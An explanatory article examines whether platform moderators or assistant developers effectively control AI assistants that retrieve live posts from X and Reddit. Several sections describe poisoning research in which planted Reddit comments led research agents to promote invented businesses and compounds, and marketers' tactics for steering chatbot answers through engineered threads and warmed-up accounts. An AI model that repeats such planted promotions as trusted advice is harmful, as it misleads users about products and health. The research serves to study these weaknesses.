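# How a platform's content moderation shapes AI assistants that retrieve live user posts

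## How assistants read live posts, and where moderation and ranking come in

A retrieval-grounded assistant is an AI assistant that searches for outside text while answering and bases its answer on what it finds. Some of these assistants search user-generated content, the text, images and video that people post on platforms such as X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit. Grok, the assistant on X, can search public posts there in real time. Reddit Answers, which Reddit launched in December 2024, writes its replies from Reddit threads. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above its ordinary search results, draw on Reddit and other websites.

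Moderation covers a platform's decisions to remove, restrict, label or leave up posts. Ranking is the ordering of posts or search results, which determines what a reader sees first or sees at all. When an assistant searches the platform, moderation and ranking can also determine part of the material it has to work with, without changing the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input into output. The assistant's developer may control neither, so people can disagree about who controls the assistant's behaviour. The platform's moderators might have some control, or the developer might keep final control through instructions and filters. Another possibility is that retrieval weakens an assistant's safeguards regardless of who wrote or moderated the text.

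Grok is a useful case because its developer publishes a detailed guide to the search tool. SpaceX acquired the developer, then called xAI, in February 2026, and it became SpaceXAI in July, as Gizmodo (2026) reported. In October, Elon Musk announced that it would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026) in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. The company also owns X, so the platform and the assistant have the same owner, whereas Google and Reddit are separate firms. Hutchinson (2026), in *X’s Grok bots get analytic search capabilities*, reported that Grok Bots, which carry out tasks in the background, can now also search and analyse X posts for any user.

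### From question to answer

*X Search*, SpaceXSI's guide for programmers, uses the example of a question about how people are reacting to the latest Tesla delivery numbers. A model can't answer this from its training data if the numbers came out after training ended, so it has to search.

SpaceXSI's *Overview* of its tools describes a loop. The model works out what information the question needs, then either calls a tool or gives a final answer. If it calls a built-in tool, SpaceXSI's servers run the search and return the results. The model processes them and repeats the loop until it has enough information, then writes an answer with citations. Each pass is a "turn", and several searches can run in parallel within one turn. SpaceXSI's *Tool Usage Details* recommends one or two turns for a quick lookup and ten or more, or no set limit, for deep research. If the programmer sets no cap, a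 default applies. When the model reaches the cap, it stops searching and answers from what it has gathered.

The model, rather than the user, writes the search queries, and they can differ from one run to the next. One run might search for "Tesla deliveries" and another for "Tesla deliveries disappointing", which would return posts from rather different groups of people.

The search service then returns ranked results, and software cuts the text to fit. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, traced this step in three open-source research agents, programs that run many searches and write a long report. Often an agent receives only the snippet from the results page, about 25 words. When it can fetch whole pages, the cutting depends on the design:

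- Co-STORM joins the pages together and keeps 1,000 words per turn of its internal conversation.
- STORM does the same with a limit of 4,000 words.
- OmniThink splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three that best match each section of the report.

The Reddit threads in these tests were typically 2,000 to 19,000 characters long. A comment near the bottom of a long thread may therefore never reach the model, even when the search returns the thread.

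The remaining posts go into the model's context, the text it reads before writing its answer. The context also includes the user's question and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers three times each, with about five hours between rounds. For questions from large communities, 41.8% of paired runs retrieved the same sources, and in 89.6% of those pairs the two answers were nearly identical. When the sources differed, only one of 8,657 pairs had nearly identical answers. So almost all the variation between runs came from retrieval, and the writing step added little. However, the bar for "nearly identical" was high, and two answers can fail it while giving the same advice in different words.

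### Searching X

Grok has four ways to search X. Keyword search uses X's advanced search operators and sorts results by Top or Latest. Semantic search matches meaning instead of exact words, so a search for the Tesla question could return a post about weak car sales that doesn't contain the word "deliveries". User search finds accounts by name or description. Thread fetch retrieves a post with the posts above it and the replies below it.

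Programmers who build products on Grok can limit the search to a range of dates. They can also list up to 20 handles (account names) to include or up to 20 to exclude, but not both in the same request. In SpaceXSI's example, the programmer excludes Tesla's own account so that the answer is based on what other people wrote. These filters apply to every keyword and semantic search, whatever query the model writes. They do not apply to thread fetches, so a reply from an excluded account can still appear in a thread someone else started.

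In one sample record from SpaceXSI, two searches fetched 44 posts, counting any repeats. An assistant may have to describe "how people are reacting" from only a few dozen posts, so it matters a good deal which posts it retrieves.

The choice between Top and Latest goes a long way towards settling that. For human users, X's *Search Recommendations* explains that Top search collects about 500 candidate posts, scores them and keeps 50. The score is

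score = 1 × engagement + 0.5 × health + 0.031 × relevance

Engagement reflects likes, replies, reposts and similar signals. Health draws on spam reports, blocks and policy violations. Relevance depends on how well the post matches the query, its age and other features. A point of engagement counts about 32 times as much as a point of relevance, but X does not give the scale of each score, so the weights alone don't show how much each score affects the ranking. Latest search skips the scoring and lists matching posts from newest to oldest, filtering out only things like spam and protected or deactivated accounts. SpaceXSI does not say whether Grok's Top results come from the same ranker that serves people.

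### Four points where someone's choice changes the answer

The platform's moderators first decide which posts are available to find. According to X's *Our range of enforcement options*, the company can require an author to delete a post, drop the post from search results, confine it to the author's profile, push it down among replies, attach a label, withhold it in one country or suspend the account. These measures would affect an assistant differently. It cannot retrieve a deleted post, but a labelled post remains available, and the model may or may not receive the label with it.

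The scope of such measures also changes over time. According to X's *California Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2024, X at first applied its restricted-reach labels only to hateful conduct, then extended them to abuse and harassment, civic integrity and violent content. A post can also lose reach without breaking a rule, for reasons that include low quality and the company's own experiments, according to X's *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited*.

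Ranking comes next. An algorithm, not X's staff, selects Top posts, according to X's *Top search results FAQs*. The people who design the algorithm therefore influence the ranking, as do the users whose likes and replies feed it. On Reddit, the equivalent signal is the vote. Goyal and colleagues found that the comments Reddit Answers used had a median score percentile of 91 within their thread, compared with 45 for those it did not use. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but 0.53% of those selected. This is a correlation, and a comment may win votes because it answers the question well, but the pattern held when the researchers tested how sensitive it was to that explanation. They also found that comments moderators posted in their official capacity had about one hundredth the odds of selection of other comments in the same thread. If Reddit's moderators shape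 these answers, they do so almost entirely by deciding which content to remove or leave up.

The developer then chooses which sources to search. Besides the handle filters on X, a programmer can restrict Grok's web search to five domains or exclude five (SpaceXSI, *Web Search*). Google applies a broader rule. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) describes how Google indexes Reddit communities with an adult label in ordinary search but bars them from AI Overviews. This exclusion depends on both the label on Reddit and Google's rule.

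An assistant's choice of sources can leave a platform with almost no influence over its answers. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov ran the same 176 questions through two commercial research agents and found that user-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. Outsiders cannot tell whether the gap comes from the search itself, a later selection step or a policy on what to cite. Judging by citations alone, Reddit's moderators have much less influence over OpenAI's agent than over Google's.

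The last step is how the model treats the text it retrieves, which the developer shapes through training and the system prompt. A model can repeat a post, attribute it, cast doubt on it or ignore it. The dispute over Grok's failures in July 2025 is largely about whether the posts or the instructions caused them. In the Cornell Tech experiments, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov planted a short promotion for an invented business in the search results and counted how often it appeared in the finished report. Once the promotion had reached the agent, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 67% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency investment in 0% to 30%. The researchers guess that the language model is more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies.

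Assistants also rewrite the posts they retrieve, which can make one person's experience read like general advice. Goyal and colleagues report that first-person singular pronouns made up 3.3% of the words in the comments that Reddit Answers quoted, but 0.06% of the words in its answers.

### Retrieval and training on the same posts

A post on X can affect Grok in two ways. According to X's help page on Grok, the assistant can search public posts while answering. X may also share public posts with Grok's developer for training. Training changes the model's weights, and the effect lasts until further training changes them again. A retrieved post does not change the weights and affects Grok only while its text is in the context.

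A privacy setting lets users keep their posts out of training, but not out of search. To keep them out of both, a user has to make the account private. Someone who has opted out of training but posts publicly can therefore find their words in one of Grok's answers minutes later.

Deletion also affects search and training differently. SpaceXSI gives an attempt to fetch a deleted post as an example of a search call that fails, but deleting a post doesn't change weights it has already helped to train. Investigators can therefore test for the source of odd behaviour by switching search off and asking the question again. If the behaviour persists, it comes from the weights or the instructions, and moderating today's posts will not fix it.

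### What "hidden alignment parameter" means

In machine learning the parameters of a model are its weights. The phrase "hidden alignment parameter" uses the word more loosely, for any setting that can change what a system does while everything else stays fixed. Two lines show where moderation fits:

answer = f(weights, system prompt, question, retrieved text)

retrieved text = g(queries, moderation, ranking, source filters, date)

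When a platform changes its moderation, an assistant may retrieve different text and answer the same question differently, even if its weights and system prompt stay the same. A change in answers caused by different retrieved text, while the model and instructions stay the same, is called retrieval-induced behaviour drift.

Exposure is the share of runs in which a given page or kind of content reaches the model. The conditional effect is the share of those runs in which the answer changes in the way the experimenters are measuring. If the content can affect the answer only by reaching the model, the overall rate is the product of the two. When Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov altered a single page, the altered text reached Co-STORM in 60.6% of runs, and the invented name appeared in 50.6% of the reports from those runs, or 30.7% of all reports. A moderator who removed the text would aim to lower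 the exposure rate, while a developer who trained the model to distrust it would aim to lower the conditional effect.

The parameter is "hidden" in the sense that a developer's tests can fail to record it. Suppose a developer asks an assistant the same thousand questions in March and in June and saves only the answers. If the answers shift, the developer can't tell from those records whether the posts changed or the answers varied by chance between runs. If the developer had also saved the retrieved text, they could inspect the cause. The parameter can be hidden in this sense without being secret, and X publishes its rules and a version of its ranking formula. Outside testers have a harder time because SpaceXSI's programming interface shows them the queries the model sent and the sources it cited, but not the text that the search tool gave the model.

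Alignment is about whether an assistant behaves as its developer and the public intend. "Values" here refers only to behaviour: what the assistant refuses, which side it takes on contested questions and whom it treats as an authority. By this definition, most changes in an answer are not changes of values. Grok changes a fact if it gives the right delivery figure after moderators remove posts with a false one, and it changes a recommendation if it begins to advise against buying the car. Its values change if, say, it starts to treat Tesla's own account of a disputed crash as final. An experiment that changes only facts or restaurant tips is therefore weak evidence about values.

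### Four tests of effective control

Effective control is the power to change an assistant's behaviour in practice, whether or not anyone assigned or intended that power. Four questions help identify who has it.

Changing an assistant's input does not always change its behaviour. If forty posts make the same point, a moderator who removes one of them probably won't change the assistant's answer.

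Moderation can change an assistant's answers quickly. Once a platform removes a post, the next search can leave it out. A developer can also rewrite a system prompt quickly, but retraining a model is slow. Speed matters most during breaking news, when answers depend most on fresh posts.

X can act on a single post, or on one account in one country, but a change to the ranking formula affects every search that uses it. Acting precisely on posts also doesn't give X the same precision over an assistant's answers, because moderators do not know which questions will bring a given post into the assistant's context. A developer, however, can write an instruction for the assistant that applies to only one topic.

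A developer can decline to use text that the platform has left up, as Google does with Reddit's adult communities, but it cannot easily restore text that the platform has taken down unless a copy survives somewhere else that the assistant can search. Goyal and colleagues similarly point out that, in Reddit Answers, a better writing model cannot recover a perspective that the search never retrieved. It is harder to tell who can overrule whom with Grok and X, because a single company owns both and can settle any disagreement between its moderators and its model developers in private.

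## The case that a platform's moderators help set an assistant's values

Harold Triedman, who ran the planted-promotion experiments at Cornell Tech with Zhang and Shmatikov, said in an interview for 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that language models "export their trust" to the moderation on sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. A research agent works rather like ten people who each search Google and read the first ten results. It relies on the "judgment and taste" of Wikipedia's editors and the volunteers who moderate subreddits, Reddit's topic communities, because they have already removed some of the bad material.

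Triedman was talking about reliability, so a claim about values needs a further step. If an assistant accepts whatever survives moderation, it treats the moderators as an authority, and their standard for what may stay up becomes part of the standard behind its answers. Defenders of this view need to claim only that moderators have some of the control over the assistant.

### The steps of the argument

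The argument depends on assistants reading many user posts. Zhang and colleagues found that user-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages their three open-source agents retrieved, and that more than half of it came from Reddit. The agents also retrieved the same pages repeatedly. One YouTube video appeared for all eleven questions in a set about comparing products, so removing a single page can affect the answers to many differently worded questions. The researchers chose topics on which people often ask forums for advice, so the share is probably lower for questions in general.

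Platforms must also decide which posts stay up and which rank high. On Reddit, many people make those decisions. The company bans spam across the site but has no general policy on AI-written content, according to Tech Brew, and many subreddits have written their own rules or banned it. An assistant that draws on two subreddits may read text moderated under quite different rules.

Finally, the argument requires that models repeat what they read without much checking. Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government article almost the same. Triedman added that many models treat similarity to the question as a sign of accuracy, so a snippet of 11 to 15 words that echoes the question can be very persuasive. This is the least secure part of the argument, because the agents in the Cornell experiments wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model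 from 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool.

One planted comment does not change an assistant's values, but a moderation rule comes closer because moderators apply it to every post of a certain kind. The quirks of individual posters may cancel out over a few hundred answers, but a rule that removes every post in favour of some drug or political party biases them all in the same direction.

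### A worked example

Suppose people have written 1,000 posts about a new refugee centre and 60 of them are hostile to refugees. A user asks an assistant what people think of the centre, and the assistant reads 20 of the posts. These numbers are invented.

The number of hostile posts it can expect to read is

20 × (w × h) / (w × h + 940)

Here h is the number of hostile posts still up, 940 is the number of other posts, and w is how many times as likely the ranking is to pick a given hostile post as a given other post. With neutral ranking, w is 1. If hostile posts attract more replies and the ranking favors posts with more replies, w might be 4.

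| Case | Arithmetic | Hostile posts expected among the 20 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ranking, no removals | 20 × 60 / 1,000 | 1.2 | 71% |
| Moderators remove half the hostile posts | 20 × 30 / 970 | 0.6 | 47% |
| Ranking favours hostile posts fourfold | 20 × 240 / 1,180 | 4.1 | 99% |
| Both | 20 × 120 / 1,060 | 2.3 | 91% |

Removing half the hostile posts cuts the number the assistant is expected to read by about half, whether the ranking is neutral or favours hostility. But when the ranking favours hostility, the assistant is still expected to read 2.3 hostile posts after the removals, nearly twice the 1.2 it would read under neutral ranking with no moderation. To bring the number down to 1.2, the moderators would have to remove 45 of the 60 hostile posts.

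In the formula, removal and ranking matter only through the product w × h, so halving the number of hostile posts has the same effect as halving the boost they get. But removing every hostile post brings the product to zero whatever the ranking, while ranking can raise the product as well as lower it. Volunteer moderators on Reddit can remove posts, but the ranking depends largely on other users' votes. On X, the company controls both. The example therefore gives more support to the claim that platforms shape what an assistant reads than to the claim that moderators do.

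The last column of the table gives the exposure rate for hostile posts, which matters if a single post is enough to change the assistant's answer. In that case, removing half the posts under the hostile ranking helps very little, because exposure falls only from 99% to 91%. If the assistant instead reports the majority view among the posts, even four hostile posts out of 20 may not change its answer. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the conditional effect, which can't be determined from this arithmetic.

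There is also no obviously correct number of hostile posts for an assistant to read. If 6% of the posts were hostile, an assistant that reads, on average, 1.2 hostile posts out of 20 has an accurate sample of what people wrote. After moderators remove some of those posts, it will tend to report hostility as rarer than it was. Some people would welcome that and others would call it censorship, and the platform's rule on hateful posts partly decides which result users get. In this case moderation comes close to affecting values in the sense used here, because it affects which opinions the assistant presents as normal.

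### Vendors and volunteers on r/biohackers

In late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers stopped accepting standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The subreddit covers supplements and experimental drugs and has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Some, such as insulin, are approved medicines, but members also discuss compounds tested only in animals.

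The moderators cited a surge of interest in peptides and the behaviour of the companies that sell them. "Companies are using us for AEO," they wrote in the announcement. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported the announcement in June. AEO, or AI-engine optimisation, is marketing that tries to get a product into chatbots' answers. Some marketers call it generative engine optimisation, or GEO.

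PPC Land (2026) describes how the vendors worked, based on the moderators' account. Someone posts a broad question, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. Nearly every member has an opinion, so the thread fills up, which the moderators believe makes chatbots more likely to use it. Accounts working for a brand then mention it at well-chosen places in the comments. The people running these accounts first "warm them up" by posting about unrelated things, so that they look like ordinary members' accounts. The brand pays ordinary people to run some of them.

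The moderators sent 404 Media another example. A user asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from a dose-tracking app. After the thread had attracted comments, the user edited the post to add a link to the app. The moderators believed the app's makers had written the post, and a moderator deleted the thread.

Under the new rule, members can still discuss peptides and hormones, but only in weekly "megathreads" that collect everything on the subject. This may affect assistants more than it affects people. A megathread gets long, and its general title matches few specific questions. Assistants often read only a snippet or the first part of a page, so many of the comments may never reach a model, even though the moderators have not removed them.

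The moderators also had to decide what counts as fair promotion. One told 404 Media that it was acceptable for brands to recommend themselves in comments, as they always had, but objected to agencies that engineer a whole thread. They worried about teenagers who wanted peptides to grow taller, and about punishing members who had done nothing wrong. These judgements about honesty and acceptable risk affect which advice about peptides an assistant can find, so r/biohackers is a good example for the view that moderators help set an assistant's values.

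PPC Land's account is weaker evidence that any assistant changed, because it doesn't compare chatbots' answers before and after the rule, and it notes that older threads remain available to AI systems. Moderators' influence also depends on the topic. When Zhang and colleagues asked about weight-loss supplements, their agents hardly ever retrieved the same user-generated page for two different questions, which suggests that other kinds of sites dominate that subject. But on 460 questions about less established substances, altering one search result could make an agent recommend an invented compound 10% of the time. Moderators probably have the most influence on niche subjects where there is little else to read. Even there, they would mostly change the assistant's recommendations. They would change its values if, for instance, they made it more cautious about untested drugs in general.

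### How much Reddit removes, and who removes it

Reddit said in July 2026 that its automated systems had caught 25,000 "spammy posts and comments" a day in the first quarter, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Users' exposure to spam was 20% lower than a year earlier. Reddit attributed the growth in detected spam to better tools, not to a meaningful increase in spam. But volunteer community moderators made more than 52% of all removals of posts and comments between July and December 2025.

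The company also revokes close to two million inauthentic votes a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. That is about 80 votes for every spammy post or comment it catches. Because Reddit Answers mostly draws on comments with high scores, cancelling fake votes can change what it retrieves without removing any text. In the worked example, this would lower w and leave h unchanged.

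These figures count only the spam and votes that Reddit caught. The 20% refers to what people saw on the site, not what assistants retrieved. An assistant might retrieve an old thread that hardly anyone has opened for a year.

Marketers also adapt to moderation. Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM helps brands get into AI answers, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's Reddit posts within a day. Reddit has since removed some of them, and Ahmed responds by publishing new material at regular intervals so that some is always available to cite. This could work even if Reddit eventually finds every post. The number of promotional posts online at any moment is the number published per day multiplied by the number of days each stays up, so if a platform halves the time posts stay up, a marketer can offset that by publishing twice as many per day.

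Ahmed has also found that becoming a moderator helps. Some of her customers in niche industries got chatbots to cite them after setting up new subreddits on their subjects. Whoever runs a subreddit can remove other people's posts there, so a vendor who runs one could delete criticism of its product, and an assistant that relies on moderators' judgement would then be relying on the vendor's.

Even honest moderators may not recognise a planted comment. Zhang gave the example of a restaurant tip. Real diners recommend restaurants all the time, and a moderator can't ban a sentence because it might mislead a language model. Reddit's spokesperson pointed to 20 years of experience with manipulated content and said that the site would ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human runs them. But as paid comments become harder to tell from sincere ones, moderators lose control over what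 reaches the assistant to marketers.

### Grokipedia's halted corrections

A source that nobody corrects can also change what assistants tell people. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that Grok's developer launched in October 2025. Grok writes the articles, readers suggest corrections through a form, and Grok approves or rejects them. By early 2026, Grok was also making more than three-quarters of the suggestions, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Grokipedia's review process works much like Reddit's moderation because it determines which text stays up, though Grokipedia isn't a social platform.

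Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested edits around 24 April 2026 without announcing it. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages and found no decision on any suggestion in the following three months. By then 13,002 suggestions were waiting. To check whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, the researchers submitted a plain fact, SpaceX's stock market listing in June. Other users had already suggested it, and their requests were still waiting too. The researchers also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the halt and found that none had changed.

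Spam doesn't seem to explain the halt. About 97% of all submissions were labeled as factual updates, and Grokipedia accepted about three-quarters of those until April.

The errors could spread because other companies' assistants used the site. The marketing-software firm Ahrefs counted roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. Ahrefs published these figures in March, before the halt, so the count doesn't show how often assistants cited Grokipedia after its articles went out of date. Klonick and DiResta (2026) point out in *Invisible Source Skew* that a frozen encyclopedia still looks authoritative. People who read a chatbot's answer may not know that it came from Grokipedia.

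Grokipedia began processing suggestions again in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). In *Slopopedia lurches back* (2026), the blogger Camestros Felapton found that Grokipedia now recorded several deaths that had happened since April, but that many errors remained on less prominent pages.

OpenAI and Google could stop using a competitor's encyclopedia, but they couldn't control whether the competitor corrected it. The episode therefore supports the claim that someone outside the company that develops an assistant can affect its answers. It is much weaker evidence that outsiders can affect its values, since the known errors concern matters such as whether a company has gone public.

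### Whether control needs intent

The main objection is that moderators neither want this power nor know they have it. A volunteer who deletes a post is trying to keep a forum usable and has no idea what ChatGPT would have done with the post, so it seems strange to say that the volunteer sets ChatGPT's values.

This description of moderators is already out of date in places. The r/biohackers team named AI search as part of the reason for its new rule, although it acted to protect the forum and its members, not to improve chatbots. Ahmed's customers gained citations from subreddits they had set up themselves. Many other moderators probably never think about assistants.

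The more general reply is that effective control doesn't require intent. Klonick and DiResta argue that routine decisions can reshape AI answers even when nobody involved has bad intentions. Besides Grokipedia's halt, they discuss the sudden fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit and Google's bid for the internal data of a bankrupt airline. These examples support the point about intent, but AI companies made the decisions in all of them, so the examples don't show that forum moderators have comparable power.

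Dropping the requirement of intent would also give some control to a very long list of people, including everyone who votes on Reddit and every spammer whose comment gets through. Moderators differ from them because they have standing power over all the posts in their community. A moderator can end a spammer's influence by deleting the comment, and other users normally can't restore it.

Moderators' intent and knowledge still affect what they can control and how much they are to blame. A moderator who can't see the effect on an assistant may change its answers but can't steer them towards a chosen result. Neither Triedman nor Zhang thinks Reddit and Wikipedia should have to solve the problem alone, and Zhang considers it more the AI companies' problem. Even if moderators have a share of control, the developer can still be held responsible because it chose to rely on their judgement.

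## The case that the assistant's developer stays in control

People who hold the opposing view argue that a source has only as much influence as the developer allows, because OpenAI and Google do not have to read Reddit at all. The developer decides whether the assistant searches, which search service it uses, which results it opens, how much of each page it keeps and which pages it cites. A moderator's decision affects an answer only if the post gets through all of these choices, and the developer can change any of them without asking the platform. They can accept that moderators filter what assistants read while maintaining that the developer chose to rely on that filter and can stop doing so.

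Choosing not to search prevents moderators from affecting an answer through retrieval. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reported that ChatGPT gave most of its answers to free, logged-out users without searching. Old posts may still affect such answers through training.

### Same questions, different sources

Zhang and colleagues found a gap between two commercial research agents that fits this view. On the same questions, user-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's (3 of 748). The difference in total citations, about 4 per report for OpenAI's agent and 29 for Gemini's, doesn't explain the gap. At Gemini's 12.1% rate, OpenAI's 748 citations would have included about 90 user-generated pages.

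The claim that developers are in control hardly depends on which step produces the gap, because OpenAI can change every step. The exception would be if a platform blocked the agent.

The three open-source agents allow a cleaner comparison because they all used the same Google results service and the same language model. STORM still retrieved an average of 28.4 different pages per question, while OmniThink retrieved only 5.9. The researchers also listed the user-generated pages that each agent retrieved for more than one question on a topic. Of the 181 pages on STORM's and Co-STORM's lists, only 37 were on both. Some of that mismatch is chance, since an agent's searches vary between runs, but the designs clearly differ in how many pages they retrieve.

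Design also affected how often an agent's reports named the invented business once a planted promotion had reached the agent. Co-STORM's reports did so 51% to 62% of the time, depending on how many pages the researchers had altered, and OmniThink's did so 23% to 42% of the time. The researchers attribute OmniThink's lower rate to a step that keeps only the text most similar to the section it is writing. A developer can therefore weaken the effect of a planted comment without retraining the model or getting help from Reddit.

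The commercial figures may not describe the products people use now. The researchers tested o4-mini-deep-research, an older OpenAI model, and ChatGPT itself may cite different pages. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, described a test in which the API matched the sites ChatGPT cited more often than it matched the exact pages.

### Reddit's fall in August 2026

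Promptwatch, a company that tracks which sites AI assistants cite, found that Reddit supplied an average of 3.83% of ChatGPT Search's citations from 18 July to 7 August 2026. From 14 to 17 August the average was 0.52%, a fall of 86.4%, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). To cause the same fall by moderation, Reddit would have had to remove about six in seven of the threads ChatGPT was citing, with no others replacing them.

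Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell in two steps, according to Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*. It went from the high 3% range to the mid 2% range on 8 August, then below 1% on 14 August. ChatGPT also began searching differently on 8 August. The share of its background searches that covered only one website rose from 0.37% to 16.8% in a day, and the average number of searches per answer rose from about 1.08 to 1.83.

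This change does not explain Reddit's losses well, although some outlets blamed it. About 83% of the searches still covered the whole web. If every search led to the same number of citations, and none of the single-site searches led to Reddit, Reddit's share would have fallen only to about 3.2%. The larger drop also came six days later. Something else probably changed around 14 August, either at OpenAI, at Reddit or in Promptwatch's data collection. Promptwatch said it could not rule out its data collection as the cause.

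A measurement fault now looks less likely, because other trackers saw Reddit fall too. Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) compared snapshots from 9 and 16 August and found Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations down 88.9%, while all other social networks combined barely moved. Torossian (2026), in *GEO Volatility*, collected figures from several trackers:

| Tracker | Measure, for ChatGPT | Before | After | Fall |
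|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptwatch | Reddit's share of citations | 3.83% (18 July to 7 August) | 0.52% (14 to 17 August) | 86% |
| Brandlight | Reddit's share of citations, consumer goods only | 1.40% (9 August) | 0.07% (16 August) | 95% |
| Cloro | Share of answers that cite Reddit | 20.6% (week of 3 August) | 4.9% (week of 5 October) | 76% |
| Discovered Labs | Reddit's share of visible citations | 0.35% (late 2025) | 0.121% (September 2026) | 65% |

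The levels differ widely because each company uses its own questions and definition of a citation. Discovered Labs' starting point is also too early to isolate what happened in August. But the direction is the same in every row, and Cloro's figures show that Reddit had not recovered by October.

Nobody outside OpenAI has established the cause. Mobilo's *Marketers put 24% of search budget into AI visibility* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied targeting anyone. Willison (2026), who writes a blog about language models, looked for an instruction against Reddit in ChatGPT's system prompt and found none. But OpenAI hides its system prompts, so Willison relied on leaked copies and on probing the assistant. A change to the search software also wouldn't appear in the prompt.

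Reddit may have contributed to the fall in citations. *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* mentions that old.reddit.com, the older version of the site, began requiring logins in July, though it treats a change in ChatGPT's retrieval as the better explanation. If Reddit had become harder to read, Google's products should also have cited it less, and they did. Promptwatch found that over the same period, Reddit citations fell 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. But a login rule doesn't easily explain why citations fell so much more in ChatGPT or why most of that fall came in one day, so a choice at OpenAI remains the most likely main cause.

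Other sites have had similar losses. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reported that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. According to Southern, government health, research and regulatory sites rose in ChatGPT's US citation ranks while explainers fell. An assistant's values, in the sense used here, include whom it treats as an authority, so this shift is closer to a change of values than a new rule about peptide posts is. The evidence is still indirect, because an assistant can cite a regulator without deferring to it.

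### What a citation count leaves out

These figures all count citations, and an assistant can read a page without citing it. If OpenAI stopped retrieving Reddit threads in August, exposure to them fell. If it only stopped showing links to them, exposure stayed the same and Reddit's moderators kept whatever influence they had.

In April 2026 Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Often Retrieves But Rarely Cites Reddit Pages, Data Shows* drew attention to this gap. The data came from Ahrefs and appear in Linehan (2026), in *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)*. Ahrefs recorded the web addresses that ChatGPT 5.2 received for 1.4 million prompts and which of them it cited. Linehan dates the prompts to February 2025, which must be a slip, since that model did not yet exist. Each address carried an internal label for the route by which it had arrived:

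| Route | Addresses returned | Share cited |
|---|---|---|
| General web search | 25.6 million | 88.46% |
| News | 3.9 million | 12.01% |
| Separate Reddit feed | 16.2 million | 1.93% |
| YouTube | 1.0 million | 0.51% |
| Academic sources | 0.2 million | 0.40% |

The 1.93% is the share of addresses from the Reddit feed that ChatGPT cited. It excludes Reddit threads found through ordinary web search, which are counted in the first row. The feed also accounted for 67.8% of all the addresses that ChatGPT received but did not cite. Linehan does not make the comparison, but the table implies that the feed supplied about 35% of the addresses returned and 1.3% of those cited. Measuring Reddit's place in ChatGPT's retrieval by citations alone would therefore miss nearly all of the feed.

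ChatGPT first receives a list of results, each with a title, an address and sometimes a snippet, and then selects which pages to open. The count may therefore include addresses of pages it never opened, so the data are not enough to support Linehan's conclusion that ChatGPT uses Reddit extensively to understand topics and gauge consensus.

Only 14.81% of all the uncited addresses, or about 3.5 million, had a snippet. Even if all of those belonged to the Reddit feed, more than three-quarters of the feed's uncited addresses had none. ChatGPT may have received little more than a title for those. But a snippet can also be missing because the model opened the whole page, which is how Linehan explains the missing snippets of cited pages. So the share of Reddit threads that ChatGPT read could be small or large.

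This weakens the evidence from both comparisons, but not the claim that OpenAI decides which sources get credit. OpenAI Deep Research's 0.4% is a lower limit on what the agent retrieved, and the August fall may overstate how much less Reddit material ChatGPT reads. The Ahrefs data also predate the August change, and Search Engine Journal cautions that the pattern may not hold for newer models.

### Invisible source skew and the fall of 2025

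Klonick and DiResta use the term "invisible source skew" for how AI companies' routine product decisions gradually shape an information environment. The companies decide which sources an assistant retrieves, which sources stay up to date and which datasets to buy for training. Each decision may make technical or commercial sense on its own. But users can't see these decisions, and often nobody outside the company can, so they are hard to contest.

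The August fall supports this account if OpenAI caused it. The earlier fall, in September 2025, fits less well. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations dropped from roughly 10% to around 2% at about the same time as Google stopped supporting "num=100", a setting that let people and software fetch 100 search results at once. After Google's change, data providers could see only the top 10 or 20.

Kevin Indig, an adviser at the software-review site G2, suggested how this could have affected ChatGPT. According to Search Engine Journal's summary, he argued that OpenAI buys search results from outside providers, and that those providers lost easy access to the deeper results, where Reddit threads often appear. Indig thought this was probably the cause.

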